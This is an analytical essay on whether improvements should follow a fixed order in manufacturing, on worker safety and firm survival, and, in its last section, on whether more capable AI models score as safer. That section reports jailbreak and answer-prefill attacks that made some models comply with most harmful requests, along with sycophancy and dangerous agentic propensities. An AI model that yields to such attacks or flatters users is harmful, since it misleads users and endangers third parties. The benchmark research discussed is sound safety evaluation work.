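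Boon-itt and Wong measured misfit with chi-square, where lower is better. The sand cone chain scored 232.10, and the rival chain, which puts cost before flexibility, scored 182.73. Some of the rival's advantage may have nothing to do with the order, because the reported degrees of freedom imply that its model had four more adjustable quantities, even though both chains have three arrows.

They then added direct arrows, so that quality could affect cost and flexibility without going through the dimensions in between. The misfit fell to 160.97 for the sand cone and 160.04 for the rival order. In theory the two figures should be equal, because a model with an arrow between every pair of dimensions has six arrows for six correlations and can reproduce any set of them perfectly. The same is true of the other 22 possible orders. The difference of 0.93 must come from some other part of the models,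 such as how they handle the individual survey questions.

Boon-itt and Wong nevertheless chose the rival order because it scored lower on the Akaike criterion, which adds a penalty for each adjustable quantity to a model's misfit. The reported scores are 286.04 and 289.87, but since both models have the same degrees of freedom, the penalties should be equal and the scores should differ by 0.93, not 3.83. The data indicate how closely the four dimensions are related but give no reason to prefer either order of flexibility and cost.

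### Direct and indirect effects

The sand cone model implies that quality lowers costs mainly by improving delivery and flexibility. If quality lowered costs just as much without them, the order of the middle layers would hardly matter. Studies can therefore test the model by comparing quality's indirect effect on costs, through delivery and flexibility, with its direct effect.

In Boon-itt and Wong's preferred model, quality had a direct effect of 0.19 on low cost. Its indirect effect, through delivery, was 0.57 × 0.17, or about 0.10, so about two-thirds of the total effect was direct. The direct effect was also larger than the indirect one for quality on flexibility (0.17 against 0.14) and for delivery on flexibility (0.11 against 0.05). Boon-itt and Wong conclude that early work on quality and delivery can help several dimensions at once, and that a company doesn't have to finish improving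 one before starting on the next.

This reading is plausible and, if right, weakens the case for a strict order but not the case for starting with quality. But a "direct effect" in such a model is only the correlation that the chain doesn't explain. Good general management of a plant could produce direct effects without quality causing anything. So could managers' general optimism, which may also have been a problem in the 1988 survey. Boyer and Lewis (2002), another study in Bortolotti and colleagues' table, reported such a halo effect in managers' answers about priorities. Boon-itt and Wong checked for one and found that no single factor explained most of the variation in the answers. But a halo effect could explain far less than half of the variation and still produce direct effects of 0.1 or 0.2.

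### Counting the plants that fit

In a study of 189 plants that Boon-itt and Wong took as their model, Schroeder and colleagues (2011) tried to test the order without relying on correlations. They counted a plant as strong on a dimension if it scored above the sample median. If plants build strengths in the order quality, delivery, flexibility, cost, then a plant strong on only one dimension should be strong on quality rather than, say, cost, a plant strong on two should be strong on quality and delivery, and so on.

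Schroeder and colleagues found that 47% of the plants in their sample fitted the sand cone order. They concluded that only some plants follow it and that the order probably depends on circumstances. Among the Thai plants, 52% fitted the sand cone order and 51% fitted the rival order, but most of these plants fitted both. Only 20 fitted the sand cone order alone and 18 fitted the rival alone, so Boon-itt and Wong rightly say that the test can't separate the two.

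The problem goes further than these two orders, because the test has no baseline. A plant that is strong on everything or weak on everything fits every possible order, and 128 of the 348 Thai plants in the published breakdown were like that. The same breakdown makes it possible to count how many plants fit any other order (author's calculation):

| Order | Plants that fit, of 348 |
|---|---|
| Sand cone: quality, delivery, flexibility, cost | 182 |
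| Rival: quality, delivery, cost, flexibility | 180 |
| Sand cone reversed: cost, flexibility, delivery, quality | 181 |
| Best of all 24: delivery, quality, flexibility, cost | 198 |
| Average of all 24 | 177 |

The sand cone order fits one more plant than its exact reverse and about five more than an order picked at random. Of the 88 plants that were strong on exactly one dimension, 11 were strong on quality, the fewest for any of the four dimensions.

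The median split discards the level of each score, so the count doesn't show that Thai manufacturers improve in the reverse of the sand cone order. Managers rated quality much higher (4.11 on average) than low cost (3.23). A plant with 4.0 for quality and 3.5 for cost could therefore count as weak on quality and strong on cost, even though its managers rated its quality higher. The count does show that a figure of around 50% isn't evidence for the sand cone order, and the 47% in Schroeder and colleagues' study needs a similar baseline before anyone can interpret it.

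### Data from more than one date

Narasimhan and Schoenherr (2013), writing in the *International Journal of Production Research*, used data from Hungary, Italy and Taiwan in a repeated cross-section, which surveys the same kind of plant at two or more dates but not necessarily the same plants. Boon-itt and Wong report that 49% of the plants in the study fitted the sand cone order, but that manufacturers did not follow it as they progressed. Narasimhan and Schoenherr suggested that the relative level of each strength may matter more than the order in which a company pursues them.

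Comparing surveys from two dates gives better evidence than a single survey, because it can show which dimensions improved across an industry. It can't show that any particular plant improved, since the average also changes when plants close. For example, if five plants score 3 for quality and five score 5, the average is 4. If two of the weaker plants close before the next survey, the average rises to 4.25 even though no plant has improved.

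A panel study avoids this problem by following the same plants over time. *Managing sustainability tensions under disruptive conditions* (2026) comes closer to that design, using survey data on 135 car-industry plants before and after COVID-19. Plants that had built their strengths in the sand cone order before the pandemic had fewer trade-offs during it, including trade-offs between ordinary performance and social or environmental goals. Many plants hadn't followed the order, and their trade-offs were worse. Strong links with suppliers and other partners also helped.

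Of these studies, this one bears most directly on whether order makes gains last, because it looks at how plants fared under strain. But the plants chose their own order of improvement, and managers who chose to start with quality may have been better at handling a crisis for other reasons. The study also used sequence testing to decide which plants had followed the sand cone order. If that meant looking at each plant's profile of strengths, as in the Thai study, plants that were strong on everything would count as followers, and they would probably have coped better with a pandemic anyway.

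Ferdows and Thurnheer's data on aluminium factories cover a longer period, 15 years. *Impact pathways* gives their order of improvement as safety, lower variability, codified know-how, responsiveness and then efficiency. Such data can show that one improvement came before another, but not how the same factories would have done if they had started with efficiency.

The same gap affects a story that Bortolotti and colleagues tell in support of building a broad foundation first. In March 2000, a fire at a Philips plant in Albuquerque cut off the supply of chips to several phone makers. Nokia sent 30 employees to help restore production and immediately secured capacity from other suppliers. Ericsson, which had dropped supplier relationships that seemed unnecessary, reacted slowly, missed an important product launch and lost an estimated $400 million in revenue. The story is good evidence that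 cutting too much can make a company fragile, but it doesn't show whether Ericsson would have done any better if it had made the same cuts later, which is what the sequence claim is about.

Researchers who lack data on how plants changed over time can use simulation instead. *An exploratory system dynamics model of strategic capabilities in manufacturing* models how the four dimensions accumulate, using numbers from a large international survey of plants. A researcher can use the model to compare ways of dividing resources between the dimensions, which would be slow and expensive in real factories. But the researcher decides how the simulated plants respond to quality or cost programmes, so if the survey couldn't establish which dimension affects which, the simulation can't either.

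### A hub instead of a cone

Researchers have also added dimensions to the model. In a study of Spanish manufacturers, Avella and colleagues (2011) placed environmental protection between flexibility and cost. *Extending cumulative capability models* (2020) adds innovation, on the grounds that the usual four dimensions can't explain how companies keep their strengths when conditions change. Four dimensions have 24 possible orders, five have 120 and six have 720, so each addition makes it harder to test whether one order is best.

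In *Impact pathways*, Frank Wiengarten and colleagues doubt that a single order exists. They conclude, partly from reviewing the literature and partly from talking to companies, that neither the trade-off model nor the cumulative model holds universally. In 2020 and 2021 they held repeated interviews at Lufthansa, and one of its managers became a co-author. The better companies they encountered moved their attention from one dimension to another as their situation changed, rather than keeping to a fixed order.

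The alternative they propose looks like a wheel. A company rates each performance dimension on four questions:

- How strongly does it affect the others?
- How much would the company have to change to improve it?
- How quickly does an improvement pay off?
- How much does it depend on earlier decisions?

A company invests first in the hub, a dimension that strongly affects the others, requires few changes, brings quick returns and depends little on the past. The other dimensions go around the rim and benefit from that investment. The hub could be quality, as in the sand cone, but it might differ for another company, and the same company might need a new one a few years later.

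This would explain why surveys in Ghana, in Thailand and across seven-country samples have found different orders. But a hub that varies by company and over time is compatible with any order a survey might find. Testing the idea would require managers to record their ratings before they invest, and somebody to check later whether improvements in the hub spread further than improvements elsewhere. Wiengarten and colleagues themselves describe the view as initial thoughts that need empirical confirmation.

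They also think companies do regularly and willingly trade off environmental and social goals. Customers notice late deliveries and faulty products, but they can rarely observe a company's effect on the environment and have to rely on labels and the company's own statements. The same could apply to an AI developer, since most of its customers would never find out how often its chatbot helps strangers with dangerous requests.

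### What a sound test of order needs

None of the studies above had a design like the following experiment, which would test whether a company should work on quality or cost first. The company randomly assigns 90 similar factories to three groups of 30. One group works on quality for a year and then on cost for a year, another does the reverse, and the third works on both for two years at half the intensity. All three groups spend the same amount on each programme.

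Good managers may prefer to start with quality, so if factories choose their own order, the results may reflect management skill as well as the order. Random assignment addresses this problem and also balances the groups for slack. It is easier in AI than in manufacturing because a developer can copy a partly trained model and train each copy differently.

Holding total effort fixed is hard because a factory that follows the sand cone model never stops working on quality, so it may spend more on quality than one that starts with cost. Any better results could come from the extra spending. A fair test would give every group the same total budget for each dimension and vary only the timing. It could also include a group that starts with quality and keeps some of its quality budget for later, which is closer to what Ferdows and De Meyer recommend.

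The test includes a group that works on quality and cost at once because quality first might beat cost first and still do worse than a mixture. A test with only the two orders could not detect this. It is a real possibility, since Hallgren and colleagues found that cost efficiency and flexibility develop in parallel.

Finally, the company has to measure the results both at the end of the programmes and after a delay. Suppose each programme raises its own score by 10 points, half of any gain fades each year, and order makes no difference. At the end of the second year, the quality-first group has 5 points left on quality and 10 on cost, and the cost-first group has the opposite. A researcher who measured only then might conclude that order matters a great deal, when each group is just better at whatever it did last. Two years later, the gap on each score has shrunk from 5 points to 1.25. If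 instead the quality-first group kept its savings while the cost-first group lost them, that would be the lasting improvement the sand cone model predicts.

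## Worker safety and business performance in Oregon and Ontario

Most of the factory studies dealt with quality, delivery, flexibility and cost, which all matter to customers. Worker safety is different because the people it protects don't buy the product. A customer who receives a working gearbox on time usually doesn't know whether anyone was injured making it. In this respect, worker safety resembles an AI model's refusal of dangerous requests.

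Two research projects seem to disagree about whether worker safety is good for business. In Oregon, organisations with injured workers survived longer than those without, while in Ontario, manufacturers that managed safety and production together did well at both. The same researcher, Mark Pagell of University College Dublin, led the Ontario project and is the first author of the Oregon study.

### Survival in Oregon

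In *The Tension Between Worker Safety and Organization Survival*, Pagell, Parkinson and colleagues (2020) followed more than 100,000 Oregon organisations over 25 years. They measured safety by claims for disabling injuries, which keep a worker off the job for at least three days or are likely to disable the worker permanently. Employers are less likely to leave such severe injuries unreported, according to Fisher College of Business' *Worker safety negatively relates to organizational survival, study finds*. An organisation counted as surviving as long as it kept operating, even under a new owner.

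Organisations with claims survived up to 56% longer than those without. John Gray, one of the researchers, said most of the team had expected safer workplaces to last longer, because they would attract and keep better workers.

Pagell and colleagues cite a 1982 paper by Allison on discrete-time survival models. A model of this kind divides an organisation's life into short periods and estimates the hazard $h_t$, the chance that an organisation still open at the start of period $t$ closes during it. The chance of surviving the first $t$ periods is then

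$$S_t = (1-h_1)(1-h_2)\cdots(1-h_t).$$

Small differences in an organisation's quarterly risk of closing add up over time. An organisation with a 2.5% risk each quarter lasts 10 years on average. To last 56% longer, it would need a risk of about 1.6% (author's calculation).

The 56% is an upper figure, and the benefit varied widely with an organisation's size and age. Larger and older organisations gained most from being unsafe, although they could best afford safety measures. Among companies with more than 100 employees, those with claims were more likely to survive than those without, unless their claims reached just over $9 million in a quarter, which hardly ever happens. Companies with fewer than 30 employees gained little or nothing from having claims. High claims costs were more likely to harm young, small or fast-growing companies.

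The data don't show why injuries and survival go together. Anthony Veltri, another of the researchers, suggests in INFORMS's *New Research Suggests Safe Work Protocols Can Increase the Likelihood the Business will Fail* that unsafe organisations avoid the cost of precautions and get more work done by leaving workers less spare time between tasks. This is plausible, but other causes could produce the same pattern.

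### What injury claims can and can't measure

The most obvious problem is that an organisation that lasts longer has more time to record a claim. Suppose half of all organisations last 5 years and half last 20, for reasons unrelated to safety, and each has a 5% chance of a claim in any year. Then 23% of the short-lived ones and 64% of the long-lived ones will record at least one claim. Organisations with a claim will have lasted 16.1 years on average, 65% longer than the 9.7 years for those without (author's calculation). A naive comparison could produce a gap larger than the one in Oregon even if safety had no effect.

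A survival model avoids this mistake if it compares organisations that have reached the same age and counts only the claims they have made so far. The $9 million threshold refers to quarterly claims, which suggests that Pagell and colleagues related claims to survival one period at a time. They also controlled for turnover, growth, output per worker, industry and calendar time, though they had only proxies for some of these.

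Busy organisations have both more injuries and better prospects, and these controls probably correct for this only partly. For example, a factory might lose half its orders, cut its workers' hours and close a year later. Injuries would fall before the closure because people spent less time at the machines. In the data, a safe year would come before a closure, even though the lost orders caused both. Controls for growth and output per worker would account for some of this effect, but they would miss some if headcount stayed the same while hours fell or if the proxies were rough.

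A lack of claims is also a poor sign of safety in a small organisation. At a rate of two disabling injuries per 100 workers a year, a workplace with 10 employees would have no claims in about 95% of quarters. If it were twice as dangerous, it would still have none in about 90%. With 500 employees, the figures would be 8% and 0.7% (author's calculation). Claims therefore distinguish safe from dangerous workplaces much better among large organisations. This may partly explain why the study found a stronger effect in large organisations, and the true difference between large and small ones could be smaller than it looks.

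Random assignment would remove most of these doubts, and California's workplace inspectors came close to it by randomly choosing some of the workplaces they inspected. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared these workplaces with similar ones that inspectors could have chosen but didn't. Each group had 409 workplaces, according to HealthDay. Inspections reduced injury rates by 9.4% (95% confidence interval roughly 2% to 16%, author's conversion from a logarithmic scale) and the cost of injuries by 26%. Levine and colleagues found no evidence that inspections harmed employment, sales, credit ratings or business survival.

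This is better evidence about cause and effect than the Oregon study, but the sample is small for studying closures. If 5% of uninspected workplaces closed during the study, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 3 percentage points either way (author's calculation). Inspections could therefore have raised closures from 5% to 7% without producing a statistically detectable difference.

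The two studies also examine different levels of safety. An inspector who finds an unguarded saw can prevent some injuries cheaply, and a 9% reduction in injuries may come only from such inexpensive fixes. Preventing every disabling injury could cost far more. Rosbach, in *Older, larger companies benefit from not investing in worker safety, study finds*, reports the researchers' view that preventing all harm to workers costs an organisation more than it saves. That could be true even if most organisations could afford to be somewhat safer than they are.

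### Joint management in Ontario

The Ontario project began with visits to ten workplaces, eight in manufacturing and two in distribution. *Managing Safety and Operations* (Robson, Tompa and colleagues, 2016) reports that four of the workplaces did well on both safety and operations. These four planned and monitored the two together, for example by considering safety whenever they redesigned production. The other six concentrated on getting through each day's work, managed safety separately, and did worse on both.

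Three of the four successful workplaces had started with a safety management system and later extended its methods to operations. The fourth had made safety the most important measure in its lean production system, a way of manufacturing with very little stock. This pattern fits Ferdows and Thurnheer's sequence for aluminium factories, which starts with safety. But we can't tell from four successes how many other plants adopted a safety system and got no further.

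For the second stage, the researchers contacted 1,107 manufacturers with at least 100 full-time workers, and 198 took part. At each company, an operations manager and a safety manager answered questions about the same kinds of practices: defining how to do each job, monitoring results, controlling risks and communicating about safety. The researchers sorted the companies into four groups by whether each manager's answers indicated strong practices. They treated a company as having joint management if both managers' answers did.

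The operations managers also rated their companies against competitors on cost, quality, delivery and flexibility. Safety outcomes came from workers' compensation records, compared with the average for the industry. This table gives each group's difference from the joint-management group, after controls for things like company size and overtime:

| Practices strong according to | Companies | Cost | Quality | Delivery | Flexibility | Claims for injuries with lost time |
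|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both managers | 95 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Operations manager only | 36 | 0.07 | 0.07 | −0.17 | 0.01 | 0.28* |
| Safety manager only | 32 | −0.36 | −0.49* | −0.68* | −0.51 | −0.06 |
| Neither | 35 | −0.14 | −0.43* | −0.66* | −0.36 | 0.21 |

(An asterisk marks differences significant at the 5% level. Negative numbers are worse for the four operational ratings, and positive numbers are worse for claims.)

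Companies with joint management did about as well on operations as those where only the operations manager reported strong practices, and about as well on safety as those where only the safety manager reported them. The Institute for Work & Health's *Employers that focus on both operations and safety don’t have to sacrifice* (2016) calls the two goals complementary but not synergistic, meaning that a company lost nothing on either by pursuing both, but gained nothing extra.

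The operational result is less secure than the safety result. In the table, quality and delivery are good where the operations manager reported strong practices and poor where the manager didn't. The same manager reported both, so the pattern could arise because some managers answer more positively in general. The claims data don't have this bias because they come from official records.

The finding that companies "lost nothing" is also limited by the sample of 198 companies. Comparing a group of 95 with one of 36 leaves a margin of error of about 0.4 standard deviations either way (author's calculation), so the study could have missed a moderate penalty. A trade-off with safety seems most likely to appear in the cost ratings. These didn't differ significantly between the joint-management group and any other group, even though the Institute for Work & Health lists better cost among the benefits.

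Pagell, Klassen and colleagues (2015) analysed the same 198 companies in *Are safety and operational effectiveness contradictory requirements* and concluded that safety and operations are related indirectly, through a company's routines. On this view, whether they trade off depends partly on how managers organise the work. For example, production may slow down if safety staff add rules to a finished production line, but the company may avoid this delay by designing the line for both safety and efficiency.

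### Companies with a safety certificate

Customers can't easily see how safe a factory is, but they can ask for a certificate. OHSAS 18001 was an international standard for safety management, introduced in 1999. To earn the certificate, a company had to identify hazards, assess risks, set up controls and pass an independent audit. Companies including Apple, Cisco and Tata Motors asked their suppliers for this kind of certification.

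Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014), in *OHSAS 18001 Certification and Operating Performance*, studied 211 listed US manufacturers from two years before their first certificate to two years after. They matched each one with other manufacturers, 28 on average, of similar size, industry and starting performance. For each outcome they calculated

$$\text{abnormal change} = (P_{\text{end}} - P_{\text{start}}) - (C_{\text{end}} - C_{\text{start}}),$$

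where $P$ is the certified company's performance and $C$ is the median of its matched group. For example, if a company's return on assets rises from 10% to 11% while its group's falls from 10% to 9%, the abnormal change is 2 percentage points.

Over the four years, the median abnormal change was 1.4 percentage points for return on assets and 2.0 points for sales growth. Operating income per employee rose by about $3,100 more than in the matched groups. Violations of safety regulations also fell relative to the matched groups, mostly before certification.

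Productivity began to rise when companies started preparing for certification, which suggests that the gain came from better-run factories. Abnormal sales growth was significant only in the year after certification, which suggests that customers were responding to the certificate. The companies had already been much safer than their industries, with 0.09 violations per 10,000 workers compared with 0.64, so customers could have bought from safer suppliers earlier if they had been able to recognise them.

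Gains also depended on how a factory worked. Charles Perrow's normal accident theory holds that accidents are inevitable in systems that are complex and tightly coupled. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows closely on the last, leaving little time to correct a mistake. Lo and colleagues expected companies with such systems to benefit most from better control. They used research spending and the number of workers relative to assets to measure complexity, and how small or unstable a company's inventories were to measure coupling.

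More complex companies did gain more in both profitability and safety. The results for coupling were mixed. Companies with unstable inventories gained more in profitability, and those with small inventories gained more in safety. Together with the control variables, these factors explained only about 7% of the variation in profitability gains after adjustment for the number of variables, so they would not predict any one company's gains well.

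The study doesn't prove that certification caused the gains. Lo and colleagues checked that certified companies weren't already pulling ahead in the year before the study period, which makes a long-standing advantage a less likely explanation. But a new management team might seek a certificate and modernise the factory in the same year, and about a quarter of the companies also obtained an environmental certificate during the period. The study also measured safety by violations rather than injuries, and violations depend partly on how often inspectors visit. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel note in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (2024) that standards like this one require procedures, so a certificate doesn't in itself show that fewer people get hurt.

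### Early and late adopters in China

If companies benefit from certification, they may benefit more by getting it before their competitors do. In *OHSAS 18001 and Economic Sustainability*, Jia, Chen and colleagues compared 145 listed Chinese manufacturers that earned the certificate between 2002 and 2010 with 146 that earned it between 2011 and 2013. They used much the same method as the American study, with about three matched companies for each certified one.

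Early adopters gained more. By the third year after certification, their return on assets had risen by a median of 1.5 percentage points relative to their matched groups, while late adopters had gained nothing. Jia and colleagues also report that the advantage disappeared in the fourth year, but the manuscript's table for that year seems to have two rows swapped. The row for late adopters says that 57.24% of them improved, which is possible for a group of 145 (83 companies) but not for one of 146. The yearly averages also add up only if the rows are switched back. These are the changes in return on assets since two years before certification, in percentage points:

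| | Early adopters, median | Early adopters, mean | Late adopters, median | Late adopters, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To year 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| To year 4, as printed | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| To year 4, rows switched back | 0.5 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 0.5 |

On the corrected reading, the early adopters' average gain had barely shrunk by year 4, but their median gain had fallen by two-thirds. The average increasingly reflected a minority of companies with large gains. The typical company's advantage was fading but hadn't clearly vanished.

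Adopting early may not have caused the gain. Jia and colleagues suggest that early adopters wanted the certificate because they expected it to make them more efficient, whereas late adopters were copying others or giving in to pressure. If so, early adoption is mainly a sign that a company took safety management seriously, and a reluctant company wouldn't have gained much by adopting sooner. The regressions control for company size and earlier profitability, but the study has no measure of motives.

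The sample raises further doubts. The researchers had to leave out 488 certified companies for lack of financial data, in some cases because the companies had been certified before listing on the stock exchange. That probably removed many early adopters. Most of the early group's gains also came before the late group had started, in a different period of China's growth.

In the United States, by contrast, companies that certified later tended to gain more. In Lo and colleagues' full model, each later year of certification was associated with a gain in return on assets about 0.6 percentage points larger, so a company certified in 2009 would have gained about 3 points more than a similar one certified in 2004. Since the advantage of certifying early reverses between countries, it probably depends on which companies certify and why.

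Even a clear advantage for early adopters wouldn't confirm the sequence claim. An early adopter turned to safety before its rivals did, but it may have worked on productivity for decades before that.

### Compatibility and market reward

The Oregon and Ontario results can both be true because they concern different questions. Ontario's is whether a company can be safe and still perform as well as others, and Oregon's is whether being safe helps a company stay in business.

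Suppose a factory spends $300,000 a year on machine guards and training, which prevents injuries that would have cost the factory $200,000 and its workers $400,000. Product quality and delivery times stay the same, so an operations manager comparing the factory with competitors would see no loss in either. The measures save twice what they cost, but most of the benefit goes to the workers, and the factory is $100,000 a year worse off. Over 25 years, those losses could cause it to close in a recession it would otherwise have survived.

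If joint management reduced the cost of the programme to $150,000, the factory would come out $50,000 ahead. It would also come out ahead if a certificate brought in orders that added more than $100,000 in profit. A regulator could also make the programme pay for itself by making injuries more expensive for employers, which is roughly what the Oregon researchers recommend. They accept that some companies are both safe and competitive, but conclude that these aren't the norm.

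The studies also differ in how well they cover companies that failed. Every manufacturer in the Ontario survey was still in business, so the survey couldn't detect an effect on closures. The American certification study could hardly do so either, since only 4 of its 211 companies left the stock exchange during the period. Oregon's data include companies that failed, but they record injuries, not how managers organised the work. An organisation without injury claims might have had excellent joint management, an expensive separate safety department or good luck.

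An AI developer could be in the same position as the factory. It might make its model refuse dangerous requests without losing any capability and still earn nothing from it, because the benefit goes to strangers. Showing that a safety measure doesn't reduce performance therefore isn't enough to predict that developers will pay for it.

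## Whether more capable AI models score as safer

Testing many AI models at once is like surveying many factories. It has a clear advantage over the 1988 survey, because researchers can give every model the same tests instead of relying on managers' impressions. But, like that survey, it can't show whether one property leads to the other or which came first.

Whether more capable AI models score as safer depends heavily on which safety property is measured. More capable models score higher on tests of ethical knowledge and repeat fewer popular myths, but they don't reliably refuse dangerous requests more often or cheat less.

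### How Ren and colleagues built a capability score

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) started this line of work. Its numbers are now mostly of historical interest, but later researchers still argue about its method. The study tested 26 chat models, from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters up to Llama-3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, to find out whether popular safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) measured anything other than capability.

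They began with the models' results on 12 capability benchmarks, covering things like general knowledge, common sense and school mathematics. To put these on a common scale, they subtracted each benchmark's average and divided by its standard deviation. They then combined the 12 results into one capability score for each model $i$:

$$c_i = w_1 z_{i1} + w_2 z_{i2} + \dots + w_{12} z_{i,12},$$

where $z_{ij}$ is the model's standardised result on benchmark $j$. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, chooses the weights $w_j$ that spread the models out as much as possible. Llama-3 70B scored 4.58, Llama-2 7B scored −1.86 and the small Qwen model scored −7.56. This single score captured 70.8% of the variation in the results, so a model that did well on one benchmark usually did well on the others.

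Finally, they ran the same models on each safety benchmark, reversed the scale where necessary so that a higher score was safer, and calculated the Spearman correlation between each benchmark's scores and the capability scores. This correlation compares rankings, so it is 1 if the models rank in the same order on safety as on capability, and −1 if the order is exactly reversed.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
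|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike | 0.33 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Shows less stereotyping | 0.29 |
| GCG | Resists attack strings found by a computer search | −0.28 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists prompts people wrote to get round refusals | −0.31 |
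| Sycophancy | Repeats the user's preferred answer less often | −0.67 |
| WMDP biosecurity | Knows less that could help make biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another, and Ren and colleagues counted anything below 0.4 as low. By that standard, about half of the safety benchmarks they examined were closely correlated with capability. Many were also correlated with the amount of computing used in training; for TruthfulQA, the correlation was 0.83.

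The result for weapons knowledge is almost inevitable, since a model that knows more about everything also knows more about dangerous biology. A model could still refuse to share that knowledge. The negative result for sycophancy is more interesting, because the test's design doesn't make capable models more likely to tell users what they want to hear.

The weaker correlations are quite uncertain. With 26 models, the 95% confidence interval for GCG runs from about −0.6 to 0.1, so there may be no relationship, while the interval for sycophancy runs from about −0.85 to −0.35 (author's calculation). Both intervals are too narrow, because they treat the models as independent and several came from the same developer.

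### Two readings of a high correlation

A correlation of 0.81 between capability and TruthfulQA scores could mean that greater capability makes models more truthful. Developers could then expect their models to mislead users less as they improve. But the correlation could also mean that TruthfulQA just measures general knowledge, in which case developers learn nothing new about safety from a higher score.

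Ren and colleagues mostly favour the second reading. They cite the "jangle fallacy", the mistake of thinking that two things differ because they have different names, and they use "safetywashing" to mean presenting a capability gain as progress on safety. One of their examples is the bias benchmark BBQ. Scores on its ambiguous questions correlated with capability at −0.37. Scores on its other questions, which its creators included as a question-answering control, correlated at 0.77, yet Google DeepMind had reported these scores as a safety measure.

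But we would expect a high correlation under either reading, so the correlation can't show which is correct. Ren and colleagues also need the first reading when they advise safety researchers not to work on problems that larger models will solve anyway, because that advice is good only if the benchmark measures a real safety property.

Sometimes a researcher can separate the readings by taking a measure apart. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right, and a common measure of it is the Brier score, where lower is better. For a model that is always equally confident, Ren and colleagues' breakdown of the score comes to

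$$\text{Brier} = (p - c)^2 + p(1 - p),$$

where $c$ is the model's stated confidence and $p$ is the share of its answers that are correct. Only the first part measures calibration. Suppose one model says it is 60% sure and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. Another says it is 99% sure and is right 90% of the time. It is overconfident, but its score is 0.008 + 0.09 = 0.098, which is much better. Across the chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a measure based on the first part alone had a correlation of 0.20. In this case the second reading is clearly right.

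AdvGLUE adds typos and misleading rewordings to questions from GLUE, an ordinary language benchmark, to test whether models can still answer them. AdvGLUE scores had a correlation of 0.66 with capability, but scores on the ordinary GLUE questions, which serve as a control, already had a correlation of 0.62. We can therefore learn very little about resistance to the added tricks from AdvGLUE's correlation with capability.

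For most safety properties, researchers would need an independent outcome. In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) suggest behaviour under a separate set of attacks, or harm that other people have judged independently. They warn that reusing the same questions or the same judge can make results agree because they share errors. If TruthfulQA measured a general tendency to tell the truth, models that score well on it should also stick to the truth when a user prefers a wrong answer. In the 2024 sample, the more capable models did better on TruthfulQA but worse on sycophancy, so the improvement on TruthfulQA didn't carry over.

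The most direct test would be to raise one model's capability without any extra safety training and check whether the independent outcome improves. Comparing different models can't replace this test, because a developer with more resources can put more into both capability and safety training.

### A pooled correlation that misleads

Suppose two developers each have two models, with both properties scored out of 100:

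| Developer | Model | Capability | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Older | 50 | 70 |
| A | Newer | 60 | 60 |
| B | Older | 80 | 95 |
| B | Newer | 90 | 85 |

Across all four models, the Pearson correlation between capability and safety is about 0.76. But each developer's newer model scores 10 points higher on capability and 10 points lower on safety than its older one. If we subtract each developer's averages from its own models' scores, the correlation becomes −1.

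Both figures are correct, but they apply to different questions. A customer choosing among the four models can rely on the positive one, because B's models are both more capable and safer. If B's managers used it to predict their next model, they would expect that model to be safer, when it would probably be less safe.

*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten leading models in ten languages. Across the 100 combinations of model and language, general knowledge had a correlation of −0.47 with attack success rate, so attacks succeeded less often where knowledge scores were higher. The correlation shrank to −0.03 after the researchers removed the averages for each model and each language. After allowing for some languages being safer overall, a model was hardly any safer in the languages it knew best. More capable models could still be safer for other reasons, because removing each model's average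 also removes the differences between models.

Among models from the same developer, greater capability doesn't seem to bring a consistent gain or loss in safety. On *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how AI handles human rights in people's everyday lives, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.61 points higher than Gemini 3 Flash on capability but only 0.11 points higher on avoiding harm. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) calculated separate correlations between capability and safety for six organisations with at least four models each. The correlations differed in sign, averaging −0.14 for safety from misalignment and 0.26 for resistance to jailbreaks.

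### Attacks on 32 open models

*What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, a January 2026 comparison of 32 open models, used size as its measure of capability. The models came from 13 families and had between 3 billion and 235 billion parameters. The researchers gave them about 22,000 prompts from five safety datasets and also tried several ways of steering a model's reasoning towards compliance. For each dataset they kept the attack success rate of the most effective steering method, so the final ranking reflects each model's worst case.

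Size and safety had no general relationship across the 32 models. Within families, though, larger models tended to be more vulnerable in GPT-OSS, Qwen, Llama and the models that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning examples from its R1 model, but not in Gemma. The pooled and within-family results differ here too, although some families contributed only two or three models.

Size is a rough stand-in for capability, and comparing models by size over time may be misleading because newer models can do more with the same number of parameters. Newer releases also tended to be safer. Mistral's 14-billion-parameter model from December 2025 had an attack success rate 40.2% lower than the company's 7-billion-parameter model from September 2023. The paper concludes that the developers of Qwen, GLM and Mistral were emphasizing safety more while making their models more capable. But three models from the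 second half of 2025 were less safe than Llama-3.1-8B, which was more than a year old. It seems that developers can improve safety and capability together from one generation to the next, although some did not.

The choice of attack can also greatly change how models compare. The researchers tested some commercial models with and without an attack that supplies the opening words of the model's own answer. On one dataset without the attack, GPT-5.2 complied with 0.2% of harmful requests and Gemini 3 Pro with 1.5%, so the two seemed about equally safe. With the attack, GPT-5.2 still complied with 0.2%, but Gemini 3 Pro complied with 76%.

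Studies of agents, which carry out tasks with software tools instead of just answering questions, disagree as well. *PropensityBench* (2025) measured how inclined models are to behave dangerously as agents, and found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and their ratings on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro had one of the highest ratings and was among the least safe. (Ren and colleagues had examined the same leaderboard, under its earlier name, as a measure of alignment. It is telling that later researchers used it to measure capability.)

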